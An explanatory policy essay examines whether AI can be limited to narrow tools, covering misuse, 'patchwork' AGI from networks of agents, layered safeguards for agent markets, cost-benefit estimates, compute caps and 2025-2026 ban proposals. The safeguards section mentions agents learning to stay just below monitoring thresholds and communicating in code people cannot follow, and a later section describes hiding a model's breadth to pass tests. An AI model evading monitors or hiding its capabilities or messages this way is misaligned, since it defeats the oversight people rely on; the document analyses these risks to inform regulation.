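AI has also already passed the level at which he wanted to stop. In March 2025, he thought AI tools would probably be manageable if they stayed comparable to the best systems of the time. Under his definitions, GPT-4 was strongly general and o3 was strongly intelligent. Today's frontier agents are better than both and can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they seem to be strong in all three properties. A rule that would have stopped companies from building new systems in 2025 would now restrict products they already sell.

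### Misuse of narrow systems

A system that is fully under control can still do great harm if the person controlling it wants it to. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons, but those weapons still endanger the people they are aimed at. Aguirre contrasts a pet tiger with a chainsaw, which can kill someone but won't decide to.

Biology and chemistry raise the most serious version of this problem. Software that predicts which substances are poisonous helps a drug company avoid them, and a criminal could want the same predictions. Aguirre says that a rich person can already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find a team willing to do it. A capable and obedient AI system could remove that obstacle. In a footnote he accepts that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules than other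 narrow systems, even if it never acts on its own.

Restricting AI to narrow systems might still make misuse easier to manage. A few thousand laboratories might want a specialized biology model, and its supplier could check who they are. A popular chatbot has too many users for that, and it could help a novice with all the steps that a specialized model leaves out. But checking customers works only while the supplier controls the model. Once its parameters are public, anyone can remove its safeguards, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers may release.

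Narrow AI can also cause less dramatic harms. Keep The Future Human warns about feeds that use AI to hold people's attention and manipulate them, and ranking models like Meta's already choose what people see. A country with only narrow AI would still need rules about dangerous subjects and dangerous uses. The potential for misuse shows that narrow AI is not safe, but it does little to weaken the claim that narrow AI is easier to control than general AI.

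### Specialists that add up to something general

People can connect specialized AI systems to one another, which is a more awkward problem for a narrow path. The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. It calls this the *patchwork* hypothesis.

One example is a financial report produced by four agents. The first divides up the work, the second searches for market news and company filings, the third extracts revenue and profit from the filings, and the fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first then combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. If a network of agents could do this for nearly every kind of mental work, it would amount to an AGI, although nobody had set out to build one.

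The economic case for specialists is also the reason to expect such networks. Companies that buy cheap agents for particular jobs need software to coordinate them. Tomašev and colleagues point to shared standards that already let agents find one another and exchange work. People will make more connections between agents as doing so gets easier.

The change could be gradual, or sudden when somebody introduces a much better coordinator. Either way, people might not notice, because there would be no single new model to test. A regulator could test 100 agents separately, but those agents can form 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of four, and any of these groups might be able to do something its members can't do alone.

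People could also be part of the patchwork. A network might pay a chemist to run one experiment and a courier to deliver the result, while the agents chose the goals and managed the project. Each person would see only a small task. Because the people wouldn't be in charge, Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI, though a weaker form.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the agents in the example all do work that general-purpose language models do today. A network of AlphaFold, a weather model and a mammogram reader could not write a financial report. Truly narrow systems lack the common language and general knowledge to take on one another's unfinished work. The patchwork is therefore mainly a problem for rules that allow specialized versions of general-purpose models. An economy of truly narrow systems would be much less exposed to it until somebody added a general-purpose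 coordinator.

Aguirre recommends combining systems, and would allow the combined system to be both very general and very capable if people can understand and control how its parts work together. Aguirre, Drexler, and Tomašev and colleagues agree that a system can be general even when its parts are not. Whether this solves the problem or creates a danger depends on who designs the connections between the parts.

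### Safeguards for a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection. The first is a set of rules for the market in which agents trade services. Agents would work in a partly sealed environment, or sandbox, with checks on everything that passes between the sandbox and the internet, banks or power stations. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before an agent took on risky work, it would put up a bond, which its owner would lose if the agent caused harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose suddenly. Barriers could also stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that reads sensitive data.

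The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting manipulation and letting people stop both the agent and any work it has passed to others. In the third layer, inspectors and monitoring software look for groups of agents whose joint abilities suddenly jump. They keep some warning thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. The last layer is law, including insurance, international standards and limits on how much computing power any group of agents can gather. Company law already holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together, and the paper suggests something similar for groups of agents.

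These layers work best if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each misses a dangerous event 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four miss it 0.1⁴ of the time, or once in 10,000. But if a single cause, such as a flaw in a base model that both the agents and the monitoring software use, defeats every layer 2% of the time, then at least 2% of dangerous events get through, which is 200 times as many. Drexler's services have the same weakness when they share a base model.

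Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other problems. The market is valuable because its agents affect the real world, but every connection that lets them do so can also let something harmful out. There may be too many transactions for people to check. Safety measures make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut it. Many of these measures don't fully exist yet.

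Companies may also never put their agents in a sandbox. The earlier paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that a fully open, undesigned sandbox would be the same as agents taking part in the ordinary economy, and it treats this as the default. The proposed market would have to replace arrangements that companies are already making.

A patchwork of AI agents has one advantage over a single powerful model. Inspectors can record the messages that agents send one another, while the calculations inside a neural network are very hard to interpret. Regulating the patchwork might therefore be easier than understanding a single model. But this depends on the messages staying readable, and agents might work faster in a code that people can't follow. Aguirre would give up some efficiency to keep the messages readable.

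### The profit from breaking a rule

Restrictions also have to hold when people could profit by ignoring them. Sytsma estimates that an economy that kept AI as a tool until 2045 would need other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth. That period is about as long as the "another couple of decades" that Tegmark says AGI would be worth waiting for, although an economy that waited would also need time to catch up. Aguirre's plan might cost less, because it allows self-driving cars and other narrow systems that act alone, which Sytsma's Tool World doesn't have.

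Sytsma calls these amounts "relatively modest" compared with the value of preventing a catastrophe. A restriction is worth its cost if

Δp × L > B

where Δp is how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, L is the cost of that catastrophe in years of GDP, and B is the 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP that the restriction costs.

If the American government valued a life at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would cost $3,400 trillion, or about 113 times a GDP of $30 trillion. The restriction would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of such a catastrophe by at least 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. But preventing a disaster that cost only one year's GDP couldn't justify the restriction, even if the disaster were certain to happen without it.

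At Sytsma's discount rate, a catastrophe in 2045 counts for about a fifth as much as one today, so the restriction would have to lower its probability by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. Many people would object to discounting deaths like this, but comparing undiscounted deaths with Sytsma's figures would be inconsistent.

The economic model can't settle whether these thresholds are met, because that depends on how likely AGI is to kill everyone. An estimate of 20% easily meets all of them, and an estimate of one in a thousand meets none. The model does show that a fairly small probability of extinction would be enough to justify a restriction, so opponents can't rely on growth alone.

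However, the benefit of a restriction depends on how much it reduces the risk, which may be much less than the total risk. If the United States stops and another country continues, the danger may hardly change. If a restriction has only a one in four chance of holding worldwide, does nothing if it fails, and costs the same either way, the required reduction, before discounting, rises from 1.1–2.5 percentage points to 4.2–9.9.

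Tegmark replies that countries would restrict AGI for their own sake. He calls the race between the United States and China a suicide race, because both lose if either builds something it can't control. That argument should persuade any government that agrees it couldn't control AGI, but a government that expects to control it will see AGI as a prize and may suspect that its rival does too.

Companies face a similar temptation. Suppose a company could earn $50 billion from a forbidden agent that raises the probability of the catastrophe described above by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected cost to the country is $3.4 trillion, 68 times the profit, but the company's owners bear very little of it.

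Aguirre would make developers pay for any harm caused by systems with all three properties, even if no one could prove carelessness. Executives could be personally liable and, in the worst cases, imprisoned. This should deter plenty of ordinary harm. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for damage of $3,400 trillion, and a catastrophe might leave no functioning court to sue it in.

Governments would therefore have to detect and punish violations before any harm happened. If inspectors catch 80% of violations, a fine of $62.5 billion cancels out an expected profit of $50 billion. If they catch only 10%, the fine has to be $500 billion, which few companies could pay. A rule that inspectors can check easily may therefore work better than one that describes the danger more accurately.

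### Where a rule could draw the line

The amount of computation used in training is probably the easiest thing to check. Aguirre would start by banning any model that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. He would also limit how fast models run. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, and the chips could report how people use them. AlphaFold needed about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, so the cap would not affect systems like it.

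Fine-tuning wouldn't get a general-purpose model around this cap, because Aguirre's count includes the computation that went into the base model. Suppose a legal services company spends 10²⁴ operations fine-tuning a base model that took 5 × 10²⁶. The total is 5.01 × 10²⁶, which is within the cap. For a distilled model, the count includes the teacher's training. A small model for legal work that learned from a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁷ operations would be banned, even if it could run on a laptop.

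This closes an obvious loophole, but inspectors would have to know where every model's training data came from. The dispute over whether Chinese companies distilled American models shows how hard that can be. The count also produces odd results. Waymo used Gemini to help train its cars' software, so Gemini's computation would count toward the car's total. If Gemini were over the cap, a car that can only drive would be illegal too.

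Computation is also a poor measure of breadth. The cap would allow a small general-purpose model but might prohibit an enormous weather model. Aguirre cites a study that found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in five years, so the cap would have to fall a hundredfold to keep out the same model.

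A regulator could instead test breadth directly, by giving each model problems from many fields. Aguirre's liability rules contain a version of this, exempting narrow systems from the strictest liability and defining them as systems with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks that developers specifically designed and trained them to do. Harvey's legal model shouldn't qualify for the exemption, because it still has the breadth of the general-purpose model it came from.

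But a developer could train such a model to refuse every question that isn't about law. It might then pass a simple test of breadth, even though it still had its other skills and a little more training could make it use them again. Aguirre guards against this trick for autonomy by requiring that a passive system be unable to act alone "even under modest modification." His definition of a narrow system needs a similar condition but doesn't have one. Tests of breadth also come after training, when the model already exists and somebody could steal it.

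The remaining option is to regulate how autonomously AI is used. A law firm would be allowed to ask its model about a clause, but not to let it work through a whole case and send the result to the client unchecked. This would cost the economy less, since the same general-purpose model could still do most of its work. But it would be very hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to watch thousands of law firms instead of a few chip makers, and they might never learn about an open-weight model running on a firm's own computer.

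| System | Cap on training computation | Test of breadth | Rule on autonomy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Allowed | Narrow | Not autonomous |
| Waymo's car | Depends on Gemini | Narrow | Autonomous |
| Legal model fine-tuned from a general one | Depends on the base model | General, unless testers miss its other skills | Depends on the job |
| Small model distilled from a teacher over the cap | Banned | Depends on what it learned | Depends on the job |
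| Frontier agent | Depends on the model | General | Autonomous |

The fine-tuned legal model is the hardest case under all three rules, and companies build this kind of specialized model most often. A rule that allows it also allows much of the generality the rule is meant to exclude, while one that bans it would also ban most of the specialized models that businesses now use for office work.

Aguirre combines the approaches. A system that is strong in only one of his three properties, like AlphaFold, could be trained without permission. Developers of a system strong in two would have to register it, and before releasing it they would need independent audits and an approved argument that it is safe. A system strong in all three would need government approval before training began. Any system over the computation cap would be illegal until countries agreed to raise the cap.

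This is better than relying on a single rule, because developers would have to evade several at once. But he counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks, and that describes almost any capable general-purpose model, however its owner uses it. A legal agent would therefore need at least registration and audits. If regulators also judged it as good as human experts across a broad range of tasks, its developer would need permission before training it.

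### Proposals that spare narrow AI

Aguirre's plan is the clearest proposal from 2025 or 2026 for a halt that exempts narrow AI. The American government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the plan's cap, while smaller projects continued. Most narrow systems are far below the cap. The exemption is incomplete because the cap also applies to narrow systems, and expert virology models would probably face extra rules.

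Tegmark takes a similar position. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* summarizes a 2025 talk in which he proposed prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public accepts it and scientists can show that it is safe. Developers could keep building systems with one or two of the three properties, such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars.

Other proposals from 2026 focus more on limiting how capable AI becomes than on how general it is. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The same day, Miotti (2026) called on governments to prohibit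 superintelligence without waiting for another warning, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

As Cappelletti describes it, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition could cover AlphaFold, which already exceeds human ability at predicting protein structures. The sponsors presumably don't want to ban it, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as aimed at one type of AI. But a law meant to spare narrow systems should make clear that a system has to exceed people across most kinds of mental work to qualify.

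*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such an agreement would be looser than avoiding generality, because companies could keep building and selling general systems and would only have to make them more capable in steps.
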